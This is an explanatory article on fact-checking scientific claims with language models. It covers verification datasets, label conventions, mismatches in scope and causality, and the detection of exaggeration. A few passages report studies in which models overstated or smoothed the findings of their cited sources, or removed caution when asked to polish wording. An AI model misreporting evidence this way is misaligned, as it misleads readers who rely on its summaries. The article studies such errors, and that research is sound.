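# Scientific fact-checking with language models when claims distort the studies they cite

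## How a scientific claim is checked against a study

Scientific claim verification is the task of deciding whether a study supports a statement about a scientific finding. A model called the verifier reads a claim, such as "Rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies", and the cited evidence. This evidence is the study, or a passage, table or figure from it, that someone offers in support of the claim. The verifier returns a verdict, usually *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough information*. Many systems also return the sentences that justify the verdict (the rationale) so that a reader can check it.

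Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020) introduced the task under this name in *Fact or Fiction*, together with a dataset, SciFact. They count a statement as a claim only if it states a finding about one aspect of a scientific entity or process and can be verified from a single source. For example, a figure for how fast a virus spreads is a claim, but a demand that the government make people stand six feet apart is not.

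### Truth and support

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Finding out whether a drug works, for example, requires all the good trials of it. Wadden and colleagues thought that giving each claim a single truth label would take a systematic review by a team of experts, so they instead labeled pairs of one claim and one abstract. The same claim can then receive opposite verdicts when paired with different abstracts, and both can be correct. When they ran their own system on the claim that patients with coronavirus respond well to the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir, it found one abstract that supported the claim, reporting a fall in viral load, and another that refuted it, reporting that the drugs had failed to cure patients.

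The evidence used to check a false claim can also fail to refute it. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built *FEVER*, an earlier dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, and told their annotators to judge from the selected sentences alone. For the claim "Shakira is Canadian", where the evidence described her as a Colombian singer, they advised the label *not enough information*, because a person can hold two citizenships and annotators were not supposed to use their own knowledge. Similarly, a study can fail to support a true claim, as when "Smoking causes lung cancer" is checked against a study of asthma in mice.

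The quality of an answer and the support its citations provide can also be nearly unrelated in deployed systems. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google and collected the AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the search results. They used one model to grade each overview against criteria written by physicians and another to check whether the cited pages supported its statements. The two scores had almost no relation (a rank correlation of 0.01), and overviews without citations did about as well on the physicians' criteria as overviews with them.

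Agnoli and colleagues offer two explanations, which their data cannot distinguish. The answers may come mostly from parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training and can use without reading any evidence. Alternatively, the system may write its answer first and find matching citations afterwards.

Parametric knowledge is also a problem for verifiers. A model that has met a claim many times in training may answer *supported* regardless of what the study contains. But a verifier needs background knowledge to understand the evidence. In the SciFact example about rapamycin, the abstract mentions *Drosophila* but never fruit flies, so the verifier has to know that *Drosophila* is a kind of fruit fly. It must not substitute such knowledge for the evidence, but no simple rule separates the two uses.

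### From the document to the verdict

*Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vladika and Matthes, 2023) describes a standard pipeline of document retrieval, evidence selection and verdict prediction. Verdict prediction includes both comparing the claim with the evidence and choosing a label.

Retrieval means searching a collection for studies that bear on the claim. Older methods rank documents by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight. Newer ones turn the claim and each document into lists of numbers and rank documents by how close their numbers are to the claim's, which lets synonyms match. Both methods rank by similarity, but Deng, Wang and Stevenson (2025) point out in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* that a text can closely resemble a claim without being evidence for or against it. Relevant evidence can also rank low. For a claim about a gene variant and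 Alzheimer's disease, a strong ranking model placed one of the five relevant abstracts 302nd. Adding a verifier's scores to the ranking moved the abstract up to 27th.

If the claim arrives with a citation, this step falls away. The document is already there, and what remains is to read it properly.

Next, a model selects passages by scoring each sentence for its relevance to the claim and passing the few highest-scoring ones to the verifier. Deng and colleagues note that most systems use only abstracts. These systems leave out the tables, figures and main text, so a limitation that appears only in the methods section never reaches the verifier.

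The verifier then compares the claim with the selected passages. Researchers call the passage the premise and the claim the hypothesis. A passage entails a claim if somebody who accepts the passage and knows the field has good reason, on that basis, to accept the claim. It contradicts the claim if it gives that person good reason to reject it, and it is neutral if it does neither. These three relations correspond to the three verdicts.

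This is looser than logical proof. Wadden and colleagues require only that a domain expert could reasonably judge the sentences to imply the claim. They accept a fall in viral load as a "favorable clinical response", although the abstract never uses the phrase. Some looseness is unavoidable because hardly any claim repeats its source word for word, so someone has to decide how far a claim can differ from its source and still be supported by it.

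### Trained classifiers and prompted models

The system that Wadden and colleagues built in 2020 is typical of the older approach. It joins the selected sentences and the claim into one string of text. A neural network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text turns the string into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into three probabilities, one for each verdict. The system chooses the most probable verdict. During training, the researchers show the network claims and sentences paired with the correct verdict, and adjust it until it usually ranks that verdict highest. The classifier gives no reasons for its verdicts. It learns whatever patterns in the training pairs predict the correct verdict, and those patterns may not involve comparing the claim with the sentences.

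Current systems mostly ask a general language model, in plain language, whether a source supports a claim. The prompt in *SEVA* (2026) contains a claim, a source, the question "Is this claim attributable to the source?" and a request for a structured analysis. In one example, the claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source mentions 500 volunteers from 8 nations. The model splits the claim into two parts, finds that the number of participants matches but the number of countries does not, and answers "Not Attributable".

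Other prompts give more instructions. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) told its models to use only the supplied evidence and to watch for numbers, units, experimental conditions and qualifiers such as "approximately". If a model returns only a verdict, readers cannot tell whether it followed these instructions.

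### Where the test claims come from

Thorne and colleagues created the 185,445 claims in FEVER by having annotators take facts from Wikipedia and paraphrase them, negate them, swap one entity for another, or make them more general or more specific. Most later datasets, including those for science, adopted FEVER's three labels, but the meaning of the third, *not enough information*, varies. According to Vladika and Matthes, in SciFact it means that the abstracts contain no suitable evidence, while in other datasets it can mean that the evidence itself describes the question as open.

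Wadden and colleagues wanted SciFact to contain claims that scientists actually make, so they started from citation sentences, in which one paper refers to another. Annotators rewrote each as a short, self-contained claim. One original sentence called for future studies of a signaling pathway in fat tissue, "given the major role that IL-6 signaling plays" in a form of cardiovascular disease. The annotator kept only the part the citation was meant to support: "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease." The annotators did not see the cited paper's abstract, so they could not copy its wording. SciFact contains 1,409 claims and a collection of 5,183 abstracts.

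This method produces few refuted claims, because scientists usually cite papers that support what they say. An expert therefore wrote negations of the claims, mostly by reversing the direction of an effect, and avoided giveaway words such as "not". For example, "A high microerythrocyte count protects against severe anemia" became "A high microerythrocyte count raises vulnerability to severe anemia".

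Refuted claims in SciFact typically reverse the study's finding. This makes them clean examples, but people who misreport a study seldom go that far. A good score on SciFact is therefore weak evidence that a model can check claims that keep the direction of the finding but change something else.

### Reading the scores

An invented example can explain the four measures that recur in this field. Suppose a verifier judges 100 claims, of which 80 should be labeled *supported* and 20 *refuted*. It labels ten claims *refuted* and is right about eight of them.

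- **Precision** is the share of its *refuted* verdicts that are right: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Recall** is the share of the refuted claims that it found: 8 of 20, or 40%.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 53%. It stays low unless both are high.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all verdicts that are right. The verifier got 8 refuted and 78 supported claims right, so its accuracy is 86%.

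The verifier's accuracy is 86% even though it missed 12 of the 20 bad claims. A program that always answered *supported* would reach 80%. For this reason, many researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, which counts a rare verdict as much as a common one. In the benchmark of Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, a program that always answers *not enough evidence* would have an accuracy of 50.4% but a macro-F1 of only 0.22.

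Wadden and colleagues' system scored much lower when it had to search for the relevant abstracts itself. Its F1 for identifying and labeling abstracts was 74.7 when it was given the right ones and 47.4 when it had to find them among the collection's 5,183. In *SCIFACT-OPEN*, Wadden, Lo and colleagues (2022) enlarged the collection to 500,000 abstracts, and the best systems of the time scored at least 15 points lower than they had on the smaller one.

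Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues compared an older kind of verifier, a trained entailment classifier, with three prompted language models, giving each the same five sentences per claim. The best language model, Qwen3 8B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.79, and the classifier reached 0.32. Much of that gap comes from the set-up. The classifier processed one sentence at a time, and the rule for combining its five outputs left out their neutral scores, so it almost never labelled a claim as lacking evidence. On the SciFact claims, all of which had a definite answer, its accuracy was 74%, against 70 to 78% for the language models. The language models were also small by 2026 standards, so the result does not measure what leading models can do.

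### Why the task matters now

Claims with citations used to come mainly from people, but search engines and chatbots now produce them in enormous numbers, and few readers open the sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 overviews in March and April 2026, split them into 98,020 single-fact claims and had a language model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the point; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for the remaining unsupported claims, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

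This figure could be too high or too low. Xu and colleagues could not read social media and video pages, and if those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the rate would drop to about 5.3%. They also counted 4.4% of claims as supported when the pages backed them only by inference or in less specific terms. Counting those as failures would raise the rate to about 15%. Their queries were trending searches, half of them about sports. On the longer health questions that Agnoli and colleagues used, and with a different verifier, the cited pages supported only an estimated 56.7% of the cited statements.

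So a good deal depends on what a verifier does with a claim that its source half supports. Consider an invented trial in which 40 women over 65 with knee arthritis took drug X for twelve weeks. Their doctors chose the doses, and nobody received a placebo. The finding was that the women on higher doses reported less pain. Here are four claims that might cite it:

| Version | Claim | Change from the source |
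|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Among 40 older women with knee arthritis, those on higher doses of drug X reported less pain. | None |
| Too general | Arthritis patients on higher doses of drug X report less pain. | 40 older women have become arthritis patients at large (a specificity mismatch) |
| Too causal | Among 40 older women with knee arthritis, higher doses of drug X reduced pain. | A correlation has become an effect (a causal overstatement) |
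| Negated | Among 40 older women with knee arthritis, those on higher doses of drug X reported more pain. | The direction has flipped |

The first claim should be labeled *supported*, the two in the middle *not enough information*, and the last *refuted*. The trial doesn't establish the middle two because it included no men, no younger patients and nobody whose arthritis was only in the hands, and because the doctors may have given the higher doses to women who were in less pain to begin with. Both claims might well be true, and both share nearly all their words with the source. Only the last claim, the negated version, openly contradicts it.

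## When the claim and the study differ in scope

The claim "Arthritis patients on higher doses of drug X report less pain" is broader than the hypothetical trial it is based on. In a specificity mismatch like this one, the claim and the evidence concern the same relationship at different levels of generality.

Wadden and colleagues found three forms of mismatch between claims and evidence when they built SciFact-Open. Most often, the evidence is more specific than the claim. One claim was that teaching hospitals provide better care than other hospitals, but the abstract reported only that women with gynecological cancer survive longer at teaching centers. The evidence can also be more general, as when the claim concerns thyroid cancer and the abstract concerns cancer as a whole. In the third form, the claim and the evidence are closely related, but neither is a more specific version of the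 other. For example, one claim was that near-infrared light penetrates deeper in one imaging technique, while the abstract was about a different technique.

GRADE, a system for rating confidence in medical evidence, already lists ways in which scope can differ. As *The Semmelweis Framework* explains, it treats evidence as indirect if it differs from the question in population, intervention, comparator (what the treatment is compared with), outcome or setting. The drug X trial is limited on all five. It covered older women, the doses their own doctors chose, a comparison with lower doses, self-reported pain, and ordinary care. A claim about "patients" can also include people nobody studied, because trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, as *GRADE equity guidelines 3* points out. In laboratory research, the species can also differ.

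### When support carries over

Logicians study this question as monotonicity. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) calls a statement upward monotone in a term if it stays true when a more general term replaces that one, and downward monotone if it stays true when a more specific term does. "Some female patients improved" implies "some patients improved", so with *some*, support passes from the specific to the general. "All patients improved" implies "all female patients improved", so with *all*, it passes from the general to the specific. Someone who doesn't know whether a claim means *some* or *all* therefore can't tell which way support passes.

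Clinical trials usually report averages, and an average for all patients doesn't logically imply the same result for a subgroup, or the reverse. Suppose that half the patients in a trial are men, and that the drug lowers men's pain by 6 points but raises women's by 2. The average fall is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2 points. "The drug reduces pain on average" is therefore true of the patients as a whole but false of the women. The result for men alone doesn't establish the overall average either, because that also depends on the women.

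The claims themselves often have no quantifier. "Drug X helps patients" is what linguists call a generic, a generalization without a word such as *all*, *most* or *some*. It is weaker than *all*, since it can be true even if a few patients don't respond, but stronger than *some*, since one patient's recovery isn't enough to make it true. Generics don't mean *most* either, which *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) illustrates with everyday sentences. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only the females lay them, and "Canadians are right-handed" is false although most Canadians are.

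People apply general statements to particular cases by default, and withdraw the conclusion if they learn of an exception. If birds fly and Tweety is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, good evidence that a drug helps patients in general is a reason to expect it to help women over 80, but learning that older women clear the drug more slowly could cancel that reason. In the other direction, how strongly a result in older women supports a claim about all arthritis patients depends on whether the disease and the drug work the same way in men. An expert may know whether they do, but the abstract will seldom include that information.

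Kirkpatrick and Sterken also tested whether language models distinguish generics from universal statements. They gave 28 models a generic and a fact about an individual, such as "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", and asked whether one could reasonably infer that Chuck is cute and whether this followed deductively. They then repeated the deductive question with "All cats are cute". The correct answers were yes, no and yes, and average accuracy was 80.5%, 25.1% and 74.8%, so the models mostly answered yes to each question. They may have read the generic as *all*, missed the difference between the two kinds of inference, or simply favored yes. These models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* (2024) reviews research finding that people make a similar mistake, often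 accepting *all* where only the generic is warranted.

The labels *supported*, *refuted*, and *not enough information* are too few for claims whose scope differs from the study's. A verdict on such a pair has to record both whether the finding points the same way as the claim and how their scopes compare. If a study finds that a drink lowers the risk of thyroid cancer, and the claim is that it lowers the risk of cancer, *supported* overstates the evidence and *refuted* is wrong. *Not enough information* is the safest choice, but it groups the study with abstracts that have nothing to do with cancer.

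### How often scope differs

SciFact-Open contains 279 claims from the SciFact test set. Nobody could compare each claim with 500,000 abstracts by hand, so Wadden and colleagues ran four verifiers and took the 250 claim-abstract pairs that each scored as most likely to contain evidence. Removing duplicates left 732 pairs, and annotators found evidence in 251 of them. Adding 209 pairs from the original dataset brought the total to 460 pairs with evidence.

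For 206 claim-abstract pairs, the annotators also recorded how the scope of the evidence compared with that of the claim:

| Evidence compared with the claim | All pairs | Well-studied claims | Less-studied claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scope | 115 | 81 | 34 |
| More specific | 53 | 35 | 18 |
| More general | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Closely related | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Share with a mismatch | 44% | 35% | 58% |

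Well-studied claims tend to be short and broad. The search added 19 abstracts for "Obesity is determined in part by genetic factors" but none for "Inhibiting HDAC6 decreases survival of mice with ARID1A mutated tumors". Many studies can address a special case of a broad claim, but few can be broader than the claim itself. This probably explains why evidence was more general than the claim in 15 of the 81 pairs with less-studied claims but only 3 of the 125 pairs with well-studied claims.

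The 44% suggests how often a checker that looks for its own evidence will find a difference in scope. It is not a rate of misreporting, because the abstracts came from a search and nobody had cited most of them for these claims. Verifiers had also picked out the pairs with confidence, so they are not a random sample. Deng and colleagues cite the figure when they argue that verifiers should model hierarchies of scientific terms. That would help a verifier recognize that thyroid cancer is a kind of cancer, but it would still have to determine whether a finding about one supports a claim about the other.

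Differences in scope can also make studies seem to disagree. Of the 81 claims with at least two evidence abstracts, 16 (20%) had both supporting and refuting abstracts, and Wadden and colleagues found that a specificity mismatch was often the reason. One claim was that bariatric (weight-loss) surgery harms mental health. One abstract supported it, reporting more self-harm and more use of psychiatric services after surgery, and another refuted it, reporting fewer depressive symptoms and better self-esteem. Both studies could be right, since they measured different outcomes.

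### The labeling convention

The annotators still had to choose one of the three labels for each mismatched pair. They followed four rules that Wadden and colleagues trace to FEVER. The table compares these rules with what logic requires if the claim means *some* and if it means *all*:

| What the evidence does | Label under the convention | If the claim means *some* | If the claim means *all* |
|---|---|---|---|
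| Supports a special case of the claim | Supported | Supported | Not enough information |
| Supports a generalization of the claim | Not enough information | Not enough information | Supported |
| Refutes a special case of the claim | Not enough information | Not enough information | Refuted |
| Refutes a generalization of the claim | Refuted | Refuted | Not enough information |

The convention matches the *some* reading in every row, and never the *all* reading, because of the kind of claim FEVER contains. Thorne and colleagues told annotators that a more specific version of a claim must imply the original, and that a more general version must be implied by it. Their example was "Barack Obama toured the UK". The more specific version was that he made a state visit to London, and the more general one was that he visited a country in the EU, to which the UK then belonged. Proof of the London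 visit would prove the original claim, and proof that he had never been to an EU country would have refuted it. One visit is enough to make such a claim true, so it behaves like a statement with *some*.

Scientific generalizations don't work this way. Under the convention, the abstract on gynecological cancer supports the claim that teaching hospitals provide better care. Another abstract refutes it, because it concludes that teaching status on its own does not markedly improve or worsen patients' outcomes. The *supported* label is right only if the claim means that some kind of care is better at teaching hospitals, and the *refuted* label only if it means that care is better overall. No single reading justifies both labels, and the two studies may not disagree.

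The claim that drinking alcohol reduces the risk of cancer has the same problem. Most of the abstracts refute it, but one indicates that alcohol may reduce the risk of thyroid cancer, and the convention counts that abstract as support. The convention does worse with the narrower claim that alcohol reduces the risk of thyroid cancer. A study showing that alcohol raises the overall risk of cancer refutes the general claim, so the fourth rule labels the narrower one *refuted*. Yet the thyroid study is evidence for the narrower claim, and alcohol could raise the overall risk of cancer while lowering the risk of one type.

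The convention also favors broad claims, because a favorable result in one group of patients is enough for *supported*, while an unfavorable result in another group yields only *not enough information*. If a drug helped women and did nothing for men, every study of women would count as support for "the drug helps patients", and no study of men would count as refuting it.

A model trained on such labels learns that evidence about part of a group is enough to support a claim about the whole group, and more examples labeled this way would only reinforce the error. It would label the claim about arthritis patients and drug X *supported*, although the trial can't establish it. That label would be correct by the standard of the training data, and a test set with the same convention would score it as correct.

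Wadden and colleagues tested verifiers trained on the original SciFact, and the models' errors are consistent with weak judgment of scope. The models rarely confused *supported* with *refuted*. Far more often, they treated an irrelevant abstract as evidence or missed a relevant one. But the published error counts are not broken down by scope, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with it.

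### Finer labels and current models

Some systems compare scope phrase by phrase. *QA-NatVer* (2023) aligns each part of a claim with part of the evidence and labels each pair with a relation, such as "equivalent", "more general" or "more specific". Fixed rules then turn the sequence of relations into a verdict, so a reader can see where the scopes differ. But a related system, *Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (2022), treats "more general" and "more specific" as inconclusive when it judges whether it has found enough evidence. It replaces both with "independent", the relation between unrelated phrases.

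Other papers change the labels. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has a label for relevant evidence that doesn't settle the claim, but its "refute" label covers both contradicted claims and claims without any real evidence. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) scores claims from 1 to 5, with a 3 if the evidence supports the claim's general direction but only partly justifies its broader scope.

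*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test of scope. In it, eight models saw 1,453 citation sentences with the passages cited, and labeled each citation correct or assigned it one of nine kinds of error. The sentence was too general in 74 cases, for example because it turned a finding about Twitter into one about all social media, and too specific in 61. With extended reasoning turned on, the models' F1 scores were 0.28 to 0.53 for sentences that were too general and 0.17 to 0.52 for those that were too specific, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for passages that contained no relevant statement.

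Despite these low scores, at least one model could usually tell that a sentence with a scope error was wrong, but not that the problem was scope. If all nine kinds of error count as one, every model judged at least 94% of the citations correctly with reasoning on. Qwen-3.6-35B did best, misjudging about 32. Even if all 32 were scope errors that it had accepted as correct, it must have flagged at least 103 of the 135 scope errors as wrong in some way. Yet its F1 scores for identifying them as scope errors were only 0.28 and 0.32.

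The categories may be part of the difficulty. The two annotators often disagreed about them too, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.63 on the larger of two samples. Liu and colleagues give a real example of a citation that is too specific, in which a paper says that a survey of how many focus groups researchers use recommends three. That error turns a description into advice, which is hard to see as mainly an error of scope. The researchers also created most of the errors themselves by altering correct sentences, mainly about machine learning papers. Subtler errors in medical writing could be harder to notice.

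Reasoning helped some models a lot. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.03 on both kinds of scope error without reasoning, and 0.39 and 0.40 with it. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly worse overall with reasoning than without it, and with reasoning it had the lowest score of all on sentences that were too specific.

When a source states its scope clearly, models seem to widen that scope less often than they add details the source doesn't contain. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with an exact quote. The claim covered a wider population than the quote, such as all patients instead of patients with diabetes, in only 3 to 12 cases per model. It included details missing from the quote in 87 to 387 cases per model. They labeled a claim "partially supported" when the quote backed it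 only in part, an option that three-way schemes lack.

A "partially supported" label can also make a verifier too strict. *Peerify* (2026) includes a test in which every claim is supported because it comes from the paper it is checked against. In 55.3% of the 150 errors inspected, the verifier had found the right passage and understood it, but chose "partially supported" because the passage did not repeat one detail, such as an exact count. A verifier this strict would catch claims that are too general, but it would also reject many faithful paraphrases.

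### Revising the claim

Wadden and colleagues propose that a verifier should return both a label and a version of the claim revised to fit the scope of the evidence. For the abstract on gynecological cancer, the annotators wrote, "Teaching hospitals provide better gynecological cancer care than non-teaching hospitals." The revised claim specifies where the finding holds, which a label cannot do, and it no longer conflicts with the study that found no marked difference overall. The dataset includes 91 such revisions, one for each mismatched pair.

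A revision doesn't always make a claim safer. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes a claim as having four parts: a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary within which it applies, and a modality (whether something "may" or "does" happen). In that framework, a revision may weaken a claim or leave it equally strong, but never strengthen it. One of the SciFact-Open revisions seems to break this rule. The original claim linked one type of mutation in the gene NT5C2 to relapse of acute lymphoblastic leukemia. Because the evidence was more general, the revision reads "Mutations in NT5C2 are associated with relapse of cancer." This is weaker than the original if it means some mutations and some cancers, but much stronger if it means NT5C2 mutations and cancers in general. Also, the quoted evidence was about resistance to chemotherapy, not relapse.

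When a claim and a study concern closely related things, revising the claim to match the study can change its subject. The claim about near-infrared light became a claim about the other imaging technique, so the verifier would no longer be answering the original question. Almost any claim can become a supported one if the verifier may change it enough, so the reader needs to see the verdict on the original claim as well as the corrected sentence.

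The model that writes the revision can also introduce errors. *Paper Pilot* (2026) gave two models a carefully worded paragraph with its data and asked for a more polished and compelling version. The models overstated the findings or removed caution in all 45 cases. Strict rules about staying within the evidence reduced the rate to 60–63%. The request invited stronger wording, so a model asked to narrow a claim should do better, but its revision still needs to go through the verifier. Errors can also enter earlier, when a model extracts the claim. The extraction prompt in *SciClaims* (2025) tells the model to emphasize generalization and to rephrase a study's results as a general claim. A checker with such a prompt can widen a claim before checking it.

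Some evidence suggests that models overstate their sources less often when they have the full documents and clear instructions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, had two models write research reports and used another model to rate how far each conclusion went beyond the documents cited. With web search alone, GPT Luna 5.6 materially overstated 29% of its conclusions, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 61%. Giving the models the full documents and telling them to match their claims to the evidence reduced these rates to 12% and 25%. The documents alone reduced them only to 23% and 51%, and the instructions alone to 26% and 44%. The ratings also cover kinds of overstatement other than scope, and the models were writing new reports, not revising claims they were given.

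## When a report overstates cause, certainty or strength

A claim can describe a study's patients accurately and still overstate what the study found. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, distinguish four properties of a finding that can change when someone reports it: *causality* (the kind of relation stated), *certainty* (how confidently it is stated), *generality* (how widely the finding is meant to apply) and *sensationalism* (language meant to excite or alarm the reader).

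Suppose the drug X researchers had concluded, "In 40 older women with knee arthritis, higher doses of drug X may be linked to less pain." Each version below changes one property and leaves the others alone:

| Property | Overstated version |
|---|---|
| Causality | In 40 older women with knee arthritis, higher doses of drug X may reduce pain. |
| Certainty | In 40 older women with knee arthritis, higher doses of drug X are linked to less pain. |
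| Generality | In people with arthritis, higher doses of drug X may be linked to less pain. |
| Sensationalism | Game-changing drug X: in 40 older women with knee arthritis, higher doses may be linked to less pain. |

Real reports can change several properties of a finding at once, overstating some and understating others. Wührl and colleagues discuss a paper that found a correlation between fathers' conversations about weight and unhealthy weight control in their adolescent children. In the report, this became the claim that parents who talk to kids about their weight could cause eating disorders. The report extended the finding from fathers to parents and presented a correlation as a cause, but the word "could" made the claim less certain than the original.

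### Why a verdict misses a change of degree

When a claim turns a correlation into a cause, the right verdict is *not enough information*, as it is for a mismatch in scope. But a claim that cites an irrelevant study gets the same verdict, so a writer who receives it can't tell whether to change a verb or look for another study. The verdict also doesn't show how far the claim goes beyond the evidence. Understatement goes undetected, because a study that proves a strong claim also supports a weaker one.

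Hedged claims cause the opposite problem. "Drug X might reduce pain" is compatible with almost any result, so a verifier could label it *supported* based on a trial that found no clear effect. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked people how best to word a finding, and one objected that a researcher "doesn't need any study at all" to write a conclusion with "might" (*Generics in science communication*, 2026).

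Sensational language like "game-changing" often contains nothing to verify. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) notes that overclaims often fall outside fact-checking for this reason. Lacking a dedicated measure of overclaiming, the paper uses the certainty of a text's wording as one substitute. But certain wording is only a problem when the evidence is too weak to support it, and the evidence does support a sentence as certain as "Smoking causes lung cancer".

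### Press releases and the first detectors

Research on exaggeration began with people comparing documents by hand. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They rated causal statements on a seven-point scale. In their example about wine and cancer, the top five levels run from "is associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases".

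Among press releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger causal statement than the paper. Among releases that gave advice, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper did, and among releases about studies of animals, cells or simulations, 36% went further than the paper in drawing conclusions about humans. News stories tended to match the press release. They overstated cause 81% of the time when the release did, and 18% of the time when it did not. These figures don't count exaggeration in the papers themselves, because the papers were the baseline. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported that causal overstatement fell after the earlier study, but this timing doesn't prove that the study caused the fall.

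Sumner and colleagues' scale combines causality and certainty, ranking "might increase" below "increases". Wührl and colleagues count "might be caused by" as causation and record the doubt separately. Changing "might increase" to "increases" counts as causal exaggeration in the first study but as a change of certainty in the second, so the rates they report are not directly comparable.

Wright and Augenstein (2021), in *Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases*, turned the comparison into a task for language models. They reduced the scale to four levels: no relation, correlation, conditional causation ("might cause") and causation. A press release exaggerates if its main conclusion is at a higher level than the abstract's, and downplays the finding if it is at a lower one. Of their 663 pairs, 144 exaggerated, 113 downplayed and 406 did neither.

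Wright and Augenstein tried two approaches. In one, a model judged the pair of sentences directly. In the other, it rated each sentence separately and a rule compared the ratings. With the same small amount of training data, macro-F1 was 47 for direct judgment and 57 for separate ratings, and more training data raised the score for separate ratings to 61. The test favored separate ratings because they had derived the correct answers from such ratings. The models had most trouble telling conditional from direct causation, a distinction that often depends on a single word such as "might".

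### How often reports change a finding

Wührl and colleagues covered all four properties, with 1,600 findings in 800 pairs. Each pair matched a finding from a paper in medicine, biology, psychology or computer science with a news sentence or tweet about it. The annotators were crowdworkers with at least an undergraduate degree in a related field. In pilot studies, they had agreed very little when they judged all four properties together, so the researchers made each property a separate task:

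| Property | What the annotators did | Agreement | Change from paper to report | Best detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | Labeled each finding as causation, correlation, explicitly no relation, or no relation mentioned | Kappa 0.21 | Different in 54% of pairs | Macro-F1 0.58 |
| Certainty | Rated each finding on four levels, from uncertain to certain | Kappa 0.20 | Different in 60% | Macro-F1 0.56 |
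| Generality | Chose the more general finding in each pair, or neither | Kappa 0.20 | Report more general in 49% | Macro-F1 0.57 |
| Sensationalism | Picked the most and least sensational of four findings | Correlation 0.44 between halves of the annotations | Clearly more sensational in 40% of news and 51% of tweets | Correlation 0.61 |

Only 14% of news reports and 12% of tweets asserted causation where the paper had reported a correlation or no relation. Most of the changes in causality were of other kinds, including weaker claims and sentences that no longer mentioned a relation. Certainty also changed in both directions, mostly by one level. About a third of reports stated findings with more certainty than the paper did.

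Tweets were more general than the paper in 67% of pairs and less general in 17%, while news reports were more general in 43% and less general in 29%. All these rates probably overstate how often reporting changes a finding, because the researchers removed pairs in which the report was almost identical to the paper.

### What low agreement does to the numbers

A kappa near 0.2 means that the annotators agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. If they used the four causal labels equally often, a kappa of 0.21 means that two annotators would give the same sentence the same label only about 41% of the time (0.25 + 0.21 × 0.75). The 54% figure comes from comparing the labels of two different sentences, so disagreement between annotators can look like a change in the reporting.

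Wührl and colleagues reduced this noise by collecting three annotations for each finding and combining them with a statistical model that gives reliable annotators more weight. A standard formula for pooled ratings suggests that using three annotators would raise a kappa of 0.21 to about 0.44. Even then, two pooled labels for an unchanged finding would differ about 42% of the time. These estimates are rough because the formula wasn't designed for labels like these, but much of the 54% could be noise. The results for generality are more reliable. Random errors should make reports look too narrow about as often as too broad, so they can't easily explain why tweets were more general four times as often as they were less general.

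Noisy labels also make detection scores harder to interpret. If a quarter of the labels in a test are wrong, a verifier that is always right will score 75%, and one that scores 85% must have learned some of the annotators' mistakes. Wührl and colleagues' detectors matched the pooled labels better than individual annotators matched each other (F1 of 0.35 to 0.42). But for causality and certainty, the detectors had the easier task of choosing among three labels instead of four. Their scores can't show whether they are better or worse than a careful reader.

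The macro-F1 scores in the table also come from single runs of the best models. Over five runs, the better detector of generality averaged only 0.47. All of these detectors were small models trained on the annotated findings. The researchers also prompted Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral with the instructions the annotators had received. The best prompted scores were 0.46 for causality, 0.30 for certainty and 0.33 for generality. A prompted model came close to the trained ones only on sensationalism, with a correlation of 0.57.

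High agreement is possible. Sumner and colleagues' coders reached an average kappa of 0.88 with a detailed protocol, and spent three to four hours on each paper with its press release and news stories. Wührl and colleagues' crowdworkers judged 10 or 12 items in about 13 minutes. A strict rule about verbs and tenses is easy to apply consistently, but it may miss an exaggeration that uses none of the listed words, or flag a strong statement that the evidence justifies.

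### How newer models compare

Trained detectors no longer have an advantage over prompted models, at least for certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini which of two versions of a finding expressed more certainty, without revealing which was the original. The model first described the signs of certainty in each text, then answered on a five-point scale. The researchers asked twice, with the order reversed, and counted contradictory answers as ties.

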